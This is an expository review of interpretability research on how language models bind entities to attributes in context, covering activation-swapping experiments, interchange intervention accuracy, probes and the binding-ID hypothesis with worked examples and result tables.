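# How language models bind entities to attributes: evidence from activation interventions

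## The binding problem and how swapping activations tests answers to it

In research on language models, binding is the representation of which attribute belongs to which entity in the current prompt. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and then the question "Who loves pie?" A record of which words occurred is not enough to find the answer, Ann, because "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" has the same words but a different answer, Pete. Psychologists study a version of this problem in vision, where people can tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. In text, the problem comes up whenever a passage mentions two things of the same kind, as most passages do.

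A language model could hold such a pairing in its weights, the numbers that training fixed and that stay the same for every prompt, or in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh from each prompt. The weights can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, since it held true throughout the training text, but they can't store what Ann loves, since the next prompt may say she loves jam. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a prompt that needs both kinds of knowledge. The prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. The model can use its weights to get from Thailand to Bangkok, but it can get from Bob to Thailand only by using its activations.

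Researchers argued over whether neural networks could solve the binding problem long before large language models existed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) considered a network that represents a belief as a set of active features. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally activates features for John as agent, loving, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hating and Sally as patient, but so does the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. A separate feature for every combination would distinguish the two beliefs, but the network would then need about as many features as a language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a classical symbol system, in which "Mary" is literally a part of the expression "John loves Mary", but they doubted that it could offer an alternative to one. Smolensky (1990) responded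 in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* with a method that assigns each variable a vector $r_i$ and its value a vector $f_i$, multiplies every element of one by every element of the other (the tensor product), and adds up the results for all the pairs: $T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$. If the variable vectors are orthogonal and of unit length, multiplying $T$ by $r_k$ gives back $f_k$ exactly. If there are too many pairs for the network's capacity, retrieval degrades gradually. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether models of this sort met the challenge. This debate was about what networks could be designed to do, and experiments are needed to find out what a network does after training on ordinary text.

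### What a transformer has to work with

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer in turn adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and it is usually what they mean by "the activation" at a token. The model also receives each token's position in the text through a position encoding.

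Information moves from one token to another only through attention. In each layer, several attention heads compute three vectors from the residual stream at every token: a query, a key and a value. A head compares the query at token $t$ with the key at each token $s$ up to and including $t$, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

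Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head then multiplies the values at those tokens by their weights and adds the sum to the representation of token $t$. Roughly, a token's key determines how strongly a given query attends to it, and its value is the information the head copies from it.

The restriction $u \le t$ means that information flows only from left to right. In "Ann loves pie", information from "Ann" can reach the vector at "pie", but not the reverse. Because the question comes after the list, the vectors at the list's tokens cannot contain anything about it, so whatever they store must serve for every question that might follow. The remaining computation happens at the question's tokens, especially the last one, whose final vector determines the next word. An account of binding must therefore explain what the list's tokens store and what the last token uses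 to retrieve it.

### The variable-binding model

Someone writing a program for this task might well write the following.

1. For the $k$-th clause, store its entity $e_k$ and its attribute $a_k$ together in slot $k$.
2. When a question names an entity $q$, find the slot $k$ for which $e_k = q$.
3. Return $a_k$.

For "Who loves pie?" the search runs over the attributes instead and returns the entity. This is the variable-binding model. Its slots are variables in the programming sense, fixed containers whose contents can change. Only the number $k$ passes from the second step to the third.

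Four predictions follow. The slot number doesn't depend on the words in the slot, so the procedure should work for any words, including unpopular foods and names that are rare in the training data. It should also work for any number of entities, since nothing in the three steps makes the fortieth slot harder to find than the second. Wording should not matter either, because "Ann loves pie" and "pie is what Ann loves" put the same pair in the slot. Finally, if contents and slot numbers are separate inside the model, overwriting the content of slot 2 with "ale" should change the answer for Ann to "ale" and leave the answer for Pete as "jam".

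Researchers can partly check the first three by asking questions and counting errors. Errors would be evidence against the variable-binding model, but correct answers are only weak evidence for it. A procedure without slot numbers, which searches the text for the clause containing "Ann" and copies the other noun, gives the same answer on every prompt. So might a set of shortcuts too messy for anyone to write down as an algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) warn in *Causal Abstraction* against "just-so" stories of this kind, which fit a model's behavior but have nothing to do with its internal workings. To distinguish between procedures that always give the same answers, researchers have to intervene partway through the computation.

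### Swapping activations between two prompts

An interchange intervention runs the model on two prompts, an original and a counterfactual, and replaces chosen activations in the original run with those from the counterfactual run. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list activation patching and resampling ablation as other names for the operation. They point out that it uses only values the network reaches on some real input. This is an advantage over inserting arbitrary vectors, which can push the network into states it would never otherwise enter, although the swapped activations may still combine with the rest of the original run in unusual ways.

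Take this pair:

- Original: "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?"
- Counterfactual: "Tim loves tea, Joe loves ale. What does Tim love?"

Left alone, a competent model answers "pie" to the original and "tea" to the counterfactual. The experiment then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual and save the residual stream vector at the last token after some middle layer.
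2. Run the model on the original as far as the same layer, and put the saved vector in place of the one at the last token.
3. Let the remaining layers finish. Their attention heads still have the original list, with Pete and Ann in it, to draw on.
4. Record the answer.

The same swap is easy to make in the variable-binding model, where the slot number is 2 for the original question and 1 for the counterfactual one. If we set it to 1 and keep the original list, the procedure returns "jam". That answer would be informative because neither prompt has it by itself.

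| Answer after the swap | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| jam | The vector carried something like "the first one", without Tim or tea. |
| tea | The vector already carried the answer. The swap came after the model had fetched it. |
| pie | The vector carried nothing that affects the answer. The layer is too early, or the token is the wrong one. |
| Anything else, or no clear preference | The vector carried something the original list cannot satisfy, such as the name Tim, or the swap disrupted the computation. |

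The results of swapping activations depend heavily on the layer. In gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the information used for retrieval builds up at the last token in layers 16 to 18.

Even an answer of "jam" would not show whether the model used group index (an item's place in the list) or token position. The two prompts have the same word-for-word layout, so "the first group in the list" and "the third word of the text" pick out the same food. Distinguishing the two requires prompts that do not line up. The two lists above also share no names, so a model that searched by name would find nothing, and a null result is hard to interpret. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid this problem by using longer lists in which retrieval by position, by name and by a direct pointer to the answer would each produce a different word.

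To test the prediction about replacing a slot's content, an experimenter would instead make a swap inside the list. Using the same two prompts, they would copy the activations at "ale" over those at "pie" and then ask about both people. The variable-binding model predicts "ale" for Ann and no change for Pete. Feng and Steinhardt run such swaps across all layers at once. They hold the list's later tokens at their original values instead of letting the model recompute them, so the test covers what the swapped token stores but not how it influenced those later tokens. They describe two extreme outcomes: the token plays no causal part in the task if no answer changes, and it holds all the information needed for the answers if the model always answers as though it had received the counterfactual list. They thought both implausible, and expected the token to hold its attribute and a binding identifier,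 an abstract mark that it shares with its entity.

### Counting how often the prediction holds

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the general test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the subtotal. Suppose the original input is (1, 2, 3) and the counterfactual input is (4, 5, 6). In the hypothetical algorithm, replacing the subtotal 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 changes the output from 6 to 12. If some location in the network holds the subtotal, then copying its activation from the counterfactual run into the original run should also make the network output 12. Because one pair of inputs proves little, the network and the algorithm should also match on every other pair.

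Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(o,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{L\leftarrow c}(o) = H_{V\leftarrow c}(o)\,\big]$$

$D$ is the set of pairs of an original input $o$ and a counterfactual input $c$. $N_{L\leftarrow c}(o)$ is the network's answer to $o$ when location $L$ is set to its value on $c$. $H_{V\leftarrow c}(o)$ is the algorithm's answer after the same replacement in its variable $V$, and the bracket is 1 when the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. The measure has kept this form from early work through *PLOT* (2026), a recent method for locating variables in networks. If the score is 100% over all inputs, the algorithm is an exact, though simplified, description of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*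 (2023) calls a perfect score unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks, which is why the measure is a percentage.

This accuracy can be well below ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that gives the right output on all four of its possible inputs. The algorithm under test has two internal variables, and four inputs make 16 ordered pairs for each variable, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network's output matches the algorithm's on 26 of them, or 81.25%, so the network computes the right function somewhat differently from the algorithm.

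The same percentage means less for a short list than for a long one, because a location with no role in the task scores higher on a short list. If a list has two people and the experimenter picks each question at random, both questions concern the same place in the list in half of the pairs. The variable-binding model predicts that the swap changes nothing in those pairs, so a location with no role would score 50%. With $n$ people it would score $1/n$. Geiger, Lu and colleagues deal with this by concentrating on pairs for which the swap should change the output.

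The score also depends on which pairs of prompts are included. An account of binding could score near 100% on lists of two and do badly on lists of twenty. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) notes that the theory does not settle which pairs to include, but still uses the measure to gauge faithfulness, meaning how closely a proposed mechanism predicts what the network does.

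### Information that is present but unused

An easier way to look inside a model is to train a probe, a small classifier (usually a linear one) that predicts some property from an activation. If a probe can predict from the activation at "pie" that Ann is the one who loves pie, that activation contains the information, but the model may not use it.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues show that a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. Their example is a small network that adds three numbers. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the sum of all three, and a third holds a copy of the last number. The output depends only on the unit with the full sum. A probe reads the subtotal perfectly from the first unit, but copying that unit's value from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) leaves the output at 6. If the network added the last number to that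 subtotal, the output would be 12. They also trained BERT, an older language model, to judge how two sentences relate logically. Probes recovered the relation between the sentences' object phrases from nearly every location tested, but swapping activations showed that only a few of those locations held it in a form that affected the judgement.

Binding itself supplies a more recent case. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on lists of characters. Their probes could recover a character's trait from the tokens describing that character, and also from the tokens describing the next one. They then gave the model short lists along the lines of "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny", prompted it to name the tall character, and copied in activations from a list in which Alice and Carol had exchanged traits. When they copied the activations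 of Alice's and Carol's own sentences, the answer shifted towards Carol. When they copied those of the sentences that followed, nothing much happened, although a probe could find the traits there too. (They trained the probes on much longer descriptions, so the two halves of the comparison do not match exactly.)

The model does, however, use the second copy of the information for some questions. When Bogdan and Lindsey asked in another experiment who came after Alice, the activations at the next character's sentence did affect the answer. A swap that changes nothing therefore shows only that the model doesn't use the information at that location for the question being tested.

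Models can hold binding information that their wrong answers don't reflect. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models eight pairs of an entity and an action word, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one entity. Fourteen of the models made enough mistakes to analyse. On the questions they got wrong, a probe at the last token recovered the right word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. Changing only the entity in the question usually changed the probe's reading too, so the probe was not just detecting which words were present.

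Ravulapalli and colleagues accept that this is weaker evidence than showing that the model uses the information, so they also intervened on the activations. Whenever the probe disagreed with the model's answer, they pushed the activation at the last token away from the typical activation for the model's answer and towards the typical activation for the probe's answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average, and random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors. This is good evidence that activations at that location can change the answer. It is less clear that the model normally retrieves the binding from there, because pushing towards the typical activation for a word may promote that word regardless of how the model would otherwise have got from the list to its answer. The location's influence also varied between models. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even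 a push towards the known correct answer corrected only 18% of the errors.

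## Binding identifiers: a shared mark on an entity and its attribute

Unlike the variable-binding model, a transformer has no slot that holds an entity and its attribute together. After it reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, it has one stack of vectors at "Alice" and another at "France", several tokens away, and something in those vectors has to link the two. Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that the model gives both the same mark, which they called a binding ID. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) credits them with suggesting this first, and later accounts of binding mostly start from their proposal. Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments used LLaMA-30b, a 2023 Meta model that is now several generations old.

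### Four steps and two functions

The hypothesis goes as follows.

1. For the $k$-th pair in the list, the model forms an abstract identifier, $k$, that does not depend on the words in the pair.
2. The activations at the entity's token encode the entity and $k$.
3. The activations at the attribute's token encode the attribute and $k$.
4. When a question names an entity, the model retrieves the attribute that has the same identifier.

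The identifier serves the same purpose as the slot number in the variable-binding model, but the transformer stores it twice, once with the entity and once with the attribute.

Feng and Steinhardt write the second and third steps as two binding functions. $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ gives the activations that represent entity $e$ with identifier $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ does the same for attribute $a$. Each function covers the token's residual stream at every layer. In the example, "Alice" should hold $\Gamma_E(\text{Alice},1)$ and "Thailand" should hold $\Gamma_A(\text{Thailand},2)$. They add the strong condition that the word and the identifier are the only contents of these activations that affect the answer. In a large model, dozens of layers could add the name Alice or details of the sentence to the activations for "France", but the hypothesis is that this added information doesn't affect the answer.

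Two simpler mechanisms would also produce correct answers. The model could copy the name "Alice" into the activations at "France" and later find the country whose activations contain that name. Or it could store no link and, when asked, find "Alice" in the list and take the next country.

### Replacing one name or one country

Feng and Steinhardt sampled 100 lists of two people and two countries, each a single token, and asked in which city each person lived. Take Alice and Bob's list as the original, and suppose that in the counterfactual Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Japan. The experimenter copies the activations at "Italy" over those at "France", or those at "Carol" over those at "Alice", or both, and leaves the rest of the list alone. If the hypothesis is right, "Italy" brings identifier 1 with it, because it was in the first pair of its own list, and it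 should therefore take the place of "France" without further adjustment. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. It predicts these answers:

| Activations copied in | Alice lives in | Bob lives in | Carol lives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Bangkok | no preference |
| "Italy" over "France" | Rome | Bangkok | no preference |
| "Carol" over "Alice" | no preference | Bangkok | Paris |
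| Both | no preference | Bangkok | Rome |

The average log probabilities fit this pattern. After the country swap, the model favored the new country's capital for the first person and still favored the original answer for the second. After both swaps, it favored the new capital for the new person, and for the person whose name had been replaced, it spread its probability roughly evenly across the possible answers.

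The country swap is evidence against the name-copying arrangement. In the counterfactual run, "Italy" came after "Carol", so under that arrangement the activations at "Italy" would carry Carol's name and would not match a question about Alice. But the model answered as though Alice lived in Italy. The name swap supports the same conclusion, because the model connected "France" to Carol even though the activations at "France" were computed from a context that named Alice.

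The information was slightly more spread out than the four steps suggest. Feng and Steinhardt found that the token after a name, such as "lives", also encoded which pair the name belonged to. They therefore treated the two tokens as a unit in all their experiments.

This evidence doesn't rule out a model that simply picks the nearest country. After the swap, "Italy" is exactly where "France" was, so nearness and binding identifiers predict the same results. Feng and Steinhardt had to move activations around to distinguish the two explanations.

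### Moving activations without changing them

Some transformers add a position vector to each token's starting vector, which puts position and content together in the residual stream from the beginning. LLaMA uses rotary position encoding instead. Each attention head rotates its query and key vectors by an amount that depends on the token's position, so that the match between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is

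$$q_m \cdot k_n = (R_m W_q x_m)^\top (R_n W_k x_n)$$

Here $x_m$ and $x_n$ are the activations at the two tokens, $W_q$ and $W_k$ are matrices learned in training, and $R_m$ and $R_n$ are the rotations. If an experimenter replaces $R_n$ with the rotation for another position, the model computes attention from the question's tokens to token $n$ as if token $n$ were at that position, but $x_n$ does not change.

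Feng and Steinhardt used this to shift the two names one token at a time until they had swapped positions, then did the same with the two countries. With the names swapped, "Alice" appears to be in the second sentence, just before "Thailand". The answers hardly changed, although a model that matched each name to the nearest country would now have placed Alice in Bangkok. As the countries moved, whichever appeared later gradually became somewhat more probable, no matter which person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt call the insensitivity to these moves position independence, and treat the small effect as a bias unrelated to binding.

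The test changes only where the tokens seem to be when the question's tokens attend to them. It doesn't undo what earlier layers computed from the list. A head could have already written into the residual stream that "France" was the first country mentioned, and that record would move with the token. So the result rules out the possibility that the model looks up token positions at question time, but the identifier may still be a record of order. Later researchers have tended to interpret it that way, and *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes "content-independent ordering representations" as a common finding.

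Another possibility is that the identifier just labels a sentence, since each name shares a sentence with its country in the standard prompt. To check this, Feng and Steinhardt used a format in which Alice and Bob "live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", which puts both names and both countries in one sentence, with the names first. They concluded that identifiers are not merely syntactic. Two other formats, multiple-choice questions and long biographies, caused problems.

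### Adding and subtracting identifiers

Factorizability shows that a word and its identifier travel together, but it says nothing about how the activations combine them. Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis is that they simply add:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The content vector $f$ depends only on the word, and the identifier vector $b$ depends only on the pair's number. The identifier vectors for an entity and its attribute need not be equal, as long as some later part of the model matches $b_E(1)$ with $b_A(1)$. Smolensky's scheme needed multiplication because it put all the pairs into a single vector, where addition alone would not preserve which value went with which variable. A transformer has a separate vector for each token, so adding $f$ and $b$ is enough.

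A made-up example with three-number vectors shows how an experimenter can use the formula. Suppose that

- $f_A(\text{France}) = (3, 1, 0)$ and $f_A(\text{Thailand}) = (1, 4, 0)$
- $b_A(1) = (1, 0, 2)$ and $b_A(2) = (0, 1, -1)$

With France in the first pair and Thailand in the second, the activations are $(4, 1, 2)$ at "France" and $(1, 5, -1)$ at "Thailand". The experimenter sees only these sums and can't split them into content and identifier vectors, because adding any vector to all the content vectors and subtracting it from both identifier vectors would leave every activation unchanged.

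The difference between the two identifiers is another matter. In a list that puts France second, the activation at "France" is $(3, 1, 0) + (0, 1, -1) = (3, 2, -1)$. Subtracting the activation for France in first place gives

$$\Delta_A = b_A(2) - b_A(1) = (3, 2, -1) - (4, 1, 2) = (-1, 1, -3)$$

In the original list, adding $\Delta_A$ at "France" turns $(4, 1, 2)$ into $(3, 2, -1)$, which is France with identifier 2. Subtracting it at "Thailand" turns $(1, 5, -1)$ into $(2, 4, 2)$, which is Thailand with identifier 1. Neither country has changed, but Alice, who has identifier 1, should now match Thailand.

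For the real model, Feng and Steinhardt estimated $\Delta_A$ from 500 samples by subtracting the average activation at the first country from the average at the second. Averaging should cancel the effects of particular countries. They estimated $\Delta_E$ from the names in the same way, and call adding and subtracting these vectors a mean intervention. The scores below are accuracies against the original pairing, so a complete reversal would score 0.

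| Question about | No change | Countries altered | Names altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model almost always gave the other person's city. If the added vectors had merely damaged the activations, it would have guessed between the two cities and scored near 0.5. The last column is even harder to explain as damage, because a second disruption should not repair the first. We would expect this result if the model compares the two identifiers, since altering both restores the match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, with scores between 0.97 and 1.00.

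Feng and Steinhardt added the same vector whatever the countries were, so it could not have contained the answer to any particular question. Their results therefore can't be due to the vector promoting a particular word, although the pushes that Ravulapalli and colleagues used may have done that.

The averaged difference may still contain more than the identifier. The random vectors show that size alone doesn't explain the effect, but they are a fairly weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any few directions that matter. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, described the averaging as resting on the "hope" that content would cancel out. They also had some evidence that the estimates are imperfect. In lists of three people, they tried to exchange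 the second and third person's bindings by swapping only the part of each activation that lay in the directions picked out by the averaged differences. Directions they had found by another method, using lists of two people, worked better. They suggested that the averages might include systematic errors unrelated to binding, or that identifier vectors might vary between prompts, which a single average would miss.

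That second possibility would qualify the formula, since $b_A(k)$ is supposed to depend only on $k$. But the near-total reversals suggest that, in short lists with fixed wording, any such variation is too small to matter much. Vectors from one kind of list also often worked in another.

### Does the calibration matter?

Feng and Steinhardt corrected the accuracies in the table for LLaMA-30b's tendency to favor the country that comes later. For each place in the list, they took the median log probability of the corresponding answer over all the prompts and both questions. They subtracted that median from each individual log probability and treated the answer with the higher result as the model's choice.

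Some invented log probabilities for a single list show what this can do:

| Question about | Paris, raw | Bangkok, raw | Paris, corrected | Bangkok, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1.2 | −1.0 | +0.60 | −0.35 |
| Bob | −2.4 | −0.3 | −0.60 | +0.35 |

On the raw figures, the model answers "Bangkok" to both questions and is wrong about Alice. But Paris is much more probable when the question is about Alice than about Bob, so the model does distinguish between them. Subtracting each city's median, −1.8 for Paris and −0.65 for Bangkok, makes both answers correct.

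Feng and Steinhardt gave two reasons for thinking this correction was legitimate. First, rotary position encoding tends to weaken attention to distant tokens, so the model plausibly pays less attention to the earlier country for reasons unrelated to who lives there. Second, the correction doesn't use the right answers, so if the corrected choices are right, the information must have come from the activations. They add that giving all the countries the same apparent position could also reduce the bias without using the right answers.

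The second reason seems sound. If the choice of person made no difference to the log probabilities, the model would pick the same city for Alice and for Bob, whatever constants one subtracted, and would be right about exactly one of them. Scores near 1 for both people, or near 0 for both, therefore require activations that distinguish Alice from Bob.

Still, someone who asks the model about Alice gets the uncorrected answer. The correction uses medians computed from many prompts and the results of both questions, which the model doesn't have when it answers one question. An accuracy of 0.99 therefore means that the pairing can be recovered from the model's output probabilities, but the model's own replies could be less accurate. This result is enough to support the claim that the activations store identifiers. It supports the fourth step, retrieval, less well, because a country's position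 also influences which one the model chooses, and the hypothesis doesn't account for that. Feng and Steinhardt did not explain the size of the bias, saying that this would probably take a better understanding of how the model handles the question.

A later experiment offers some evidence that the reversals do not depend on calibration. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, ran the same three kinds of test on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The image shows two objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube. The text identifies each object by color and places a lettered item in it, for instance item P in the green object. The model is then asked what the sphere contains. Saravanan and colleagues counted the model as correct if it gave the right letter a higher raw log probability than the other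 letter.

The unaltered model was right every time. Altering the identifiers at the objects' image tokens lowered accuracy to 0.00 for the first object and 0.05 for the second, while altering them at the letters lowered it to 0.05 and 0.00. Altering both together restored accuracy to 1.00 and 0.95. Saravanan and colleagues had estimated the difference vectors from a separate set of shapes, colors and letters, so the vectors could not have carried over the contents of the test prompts. The model and task are different here, though, and a model with no errors to begin with may have had little positional bias to correct.

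### Reasoning from an altered binding

So far the model only had to report the attribute or, in the capitals task, name a country's capital. If a mean intervention changes which attribute the model binds to each entity, it should also change conclusions that depend on those bindings. Feng and Steinhardt tested this with the one-hop task. The list might place Elizabeth in the capital of France and Ryan in the capital of Scotland. The question then includes the fact that people living in Vienna, Edinburgh, Tokyo and Paris like rose, rust, orange and tan, respectively, and the model must answer which color Elizabeth likes. The model has to get from Elizabeth to France using the list, from France to Paris using its weights, and from Paris to tan using the question.

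They used the larger LLaMA-65b for this harder task, and even so it often failed:

| Question about | No change | Countries altered | Names altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Second person | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.77 |

The model reasoned from the altered binding about as well as from the one in the text. Feng and Steinhardt scored only the choice between the two relevant answers, so a score of 0.25 under the original pairing means that the model followed the altered pairing 75% of the time. Without any intervention, it followed the original pairing 73% of the time. For the second person, the corresponding figures are 72% and 79%. The scores after altering one side are further from zero than those in the capitals task mostly because this task is harder for the model.

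This is perhaps the best evidence that the model relies on the identifiers for the meaning of the list. The intervention changed the activations of names and countries, but the answer was a color that the prompt introduced only afterwards. An intervention that only promoted certain output words could not have reliably produced the right color.

Feng and Steinhardt also extended the tests from pairs to triples. A full prompt might describe a Carol and a Samuel from Italy, who like arts and swimming, and another Carol and Samuel from Japan, who like hunting and sketching. The question would then have to give both the name and the country to identify the hobby. But in the experiments they held one of the three terms constant, so that a list might contain only Carol and Samuel from Italy, and altered the identifiers of the other two. There are six ways to choose which term stays constant, which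 one the question uses and which one is the answer. In all six, accuracy was 1.00 without intervention, at most 0.03 after altering the identifiers of one term and at least 0.99 after altering those of both. They attributed the improvement over the capitals task to the model no longer having to look up a capital.

These results show that identifiers link any two of the three kinds of term, in either direction, so names have no special status as the terms that others attach to. The results are weaker evidence about three-way binding. Both statements mention Italy, so the country doesn't distinguish them and the task is just another list of two pairs. The prompt with four statements would be a real test, because the model would have to either combine the name and the country to find a single identifier or use something other than one identifier per statement.

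### What the frozen activations leave out

Feng and Steinhardt froze the rest of the list during every swap, so the model worked from a combination that no text could produce, with Carol's activations followed by activations it had computed after reading "Alice". This helps show what "France" stores. If the model had recomputed the activations at "France" with Carol's activations in place, it could have copied in her name, and the name swap would no longer have been evidence against the idea that "France" stores the person's name.

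But in the first step of the hypothesis, the model constructs an identifier for each pair, and freezing leaves this step out of the experiment because it happens before the intervention. When the model reaches "Bob", it must somehow register that another pair came before, and when it reaches "Thailand", it must work out that this country goes with Bob.

In the image experiment, Saravanan and colleagues also froze the other activations. When they altered the identifiers at the color words as well, accuracy stayed at 1.00 for both objects. They had expected this, because the sphere and the letter P still shared an identifier. Yet a reader needs the word "green" to know that P belongs to the sphere. Presumably the model used the color when it assigned the letter an identifier and didn't need it afterward. An experimenter who saw only the result with frozen activations might conclude that the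 color words played no part in the binding.

### From the two properties to the hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt also argue that identifiers are the only mechanism consistent with factorizability and position independence. They call the argument informal and consider only two pairs for simplicity.

The first constructs the binding functions. Running the model on a list in which Alice is the second person and saving the activations at "Alice" gives $\Gamma_E(\text{Alice},2)$. Any such list will do, because factorizability implies that these activations will work in any other list with the same layout. Repeating this for every name, every country and both places gives the two functions in full.

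The second part shows that the model matches identifiers. In an ordinary list, the first name and first country have identifier 1, and the second name and second country have identifier 2. Factorizability allows any names and countries to be substituted, as long as each keeps the identifier of its place. Position independence allows the two names, or the two countries, to swap places without changing the answers. Together, these operations can produce every arrangement of words, identifiers and places, and in each one the model pairs the name and country that have the same identifier.

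The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than it may sound. The number $k$ in $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ records only which place the activations came from, so the argument does not show that the activations contain a separate mark that is the same for every name. $\Gamma_E$ could be a table with unrelated entries for Alice in first place, Alice in second place, Bob in first place and so on, as long as the model could match all the first-place entries with one another. The mean interventions make such a table unlikely, because a single difference vector worked for all the names. The premises are also approximate, since Feng and Steinhardt tested both properties by averaging log probabilities over sampled lists, and an average can hide individual failures.

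The evidence for the retrieval step is also only indirect, since all these interventions change the list, not the question. Li and Webb (2026) intervened on the question in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, using small transformers trained from scratch on five-token sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next token is "tall". At the last token, which names the person being asked about, they subtracted the average activation for questions about the first pair and added the average for questions about the second, or the reverse. In a standard transformer trained on varied data, this made the model give the other person's attribute every time, even for names left out of the averages.

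They also copied activations between two sequences with the same correct answer. For example, the original could be "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice" and the counterfactual "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice". The answer to both is "friendly", but Alice's pair is second in the original and first in the counterfactual. Copying the first layer's output at the last token from the counterfactual into the original shifted the answer towards "tall". The copied activation evidently encoded something like "the first pair", which in the original is Bob's. This directly supports the fourth step, though only in models trained solely on this task. Because every sequence had the same five-token layout, the result also can't distinguish an identifier from a plain token position.

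The restriction to two pairs matters more than the informality. The bindings of two pairs can be rearranged in only one way, so a model only has to tell one pair from the other. It could pass every two-pair test described above by marking the first pair and leaving the second unmarked, without a numbered identifier for each. Feng and Steinhardt ran mean interventions on lists of three when they compared tasks and models, and these mostly worked in the larger models, but their tests of factorizability and position independence used two.

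Early results suggested that longer lists are harder. Feng and colleagues used lists of two people to build a measure of how strongly Tulu-2-13b binds two tokens. In a list of two, the measure grouped each name with its own country. In a list of three, it did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though swapping activations along the same directions could still exchange those two people's countries. They thought the method might be too noisy for more than two entities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that the models were partly responsible, because their retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of the list as the number of entities grows.

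## Identifiers as directions that encode order

If identifiers are vectors, those for different pairs could all be equally similar to one another, or those for neighboring pairs could be more similar and therefore easier to confuse. This difference doesn't matter in the variable-binding model, where two slot numbers are either equal or not, but it could matter in a transformer, because attention depends on how well two vectors match, and the match can be partial.

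### Identifiers that no list produces

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by erasing the identifiers in a list of two pairs and adding artificial ones. They used LLaMA-13b, a smaller model than in their main experiments, to save computation.

1. From lists of three pairs, they estimated the average differences $\Delta_2 = b(2) - b(1)$ and $\Delta_3 = b(3) - b(1)$, separately for names and countries.
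2. In a list of two pairs, they subtracted $\Delta_2$ from the second pair. Both pairs then had identifier 1, and accuracy fell to chance.
3. They added $\eta\Delta_2 + \nu\Delta_3$ to each pair, with different coefficients $\eta$ and $\nu$ for the two pairs.
4. They checked whether the model could again tell who lived where.

Coefficients of (0, 0) for the first pair and (1, 0) for the second restore the original identifiers. Most other choices give vectors that the model would not produce for any pair in these lists. For example, (−1, 0) is on the opposite side of identifier 1 from identifier 2.

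Feng and Steinhardt fixed one pair's coefficients and varied the other's across a grid. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two identifiers were close together. It was consistently high when they were far apart, even with negative coefficients and outside the triangle formed by the three real identifiers. So identifiers behave like positions in a continuous space, where nearby ones are hard to tell apart. The model could therefore confuse items in a long list if their identifiers are too close together.

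### Borrowing identifiers from another task

Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether identifiers from one kind of list work in another. They erased the identifiers in three-pair lists from the capitals task, then added difference vectors estimated from other tasks. Guessing would score 0.33.

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| The capitals task itself | 0.88 |
| Both names first, then both countries, with "respectively" | 0.87 |
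| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Shapes and their colors | 0.71 |
| People and their biographies | 0.47 |
| Random directions | 0.31 |
| Nothing added back | 0.30 |

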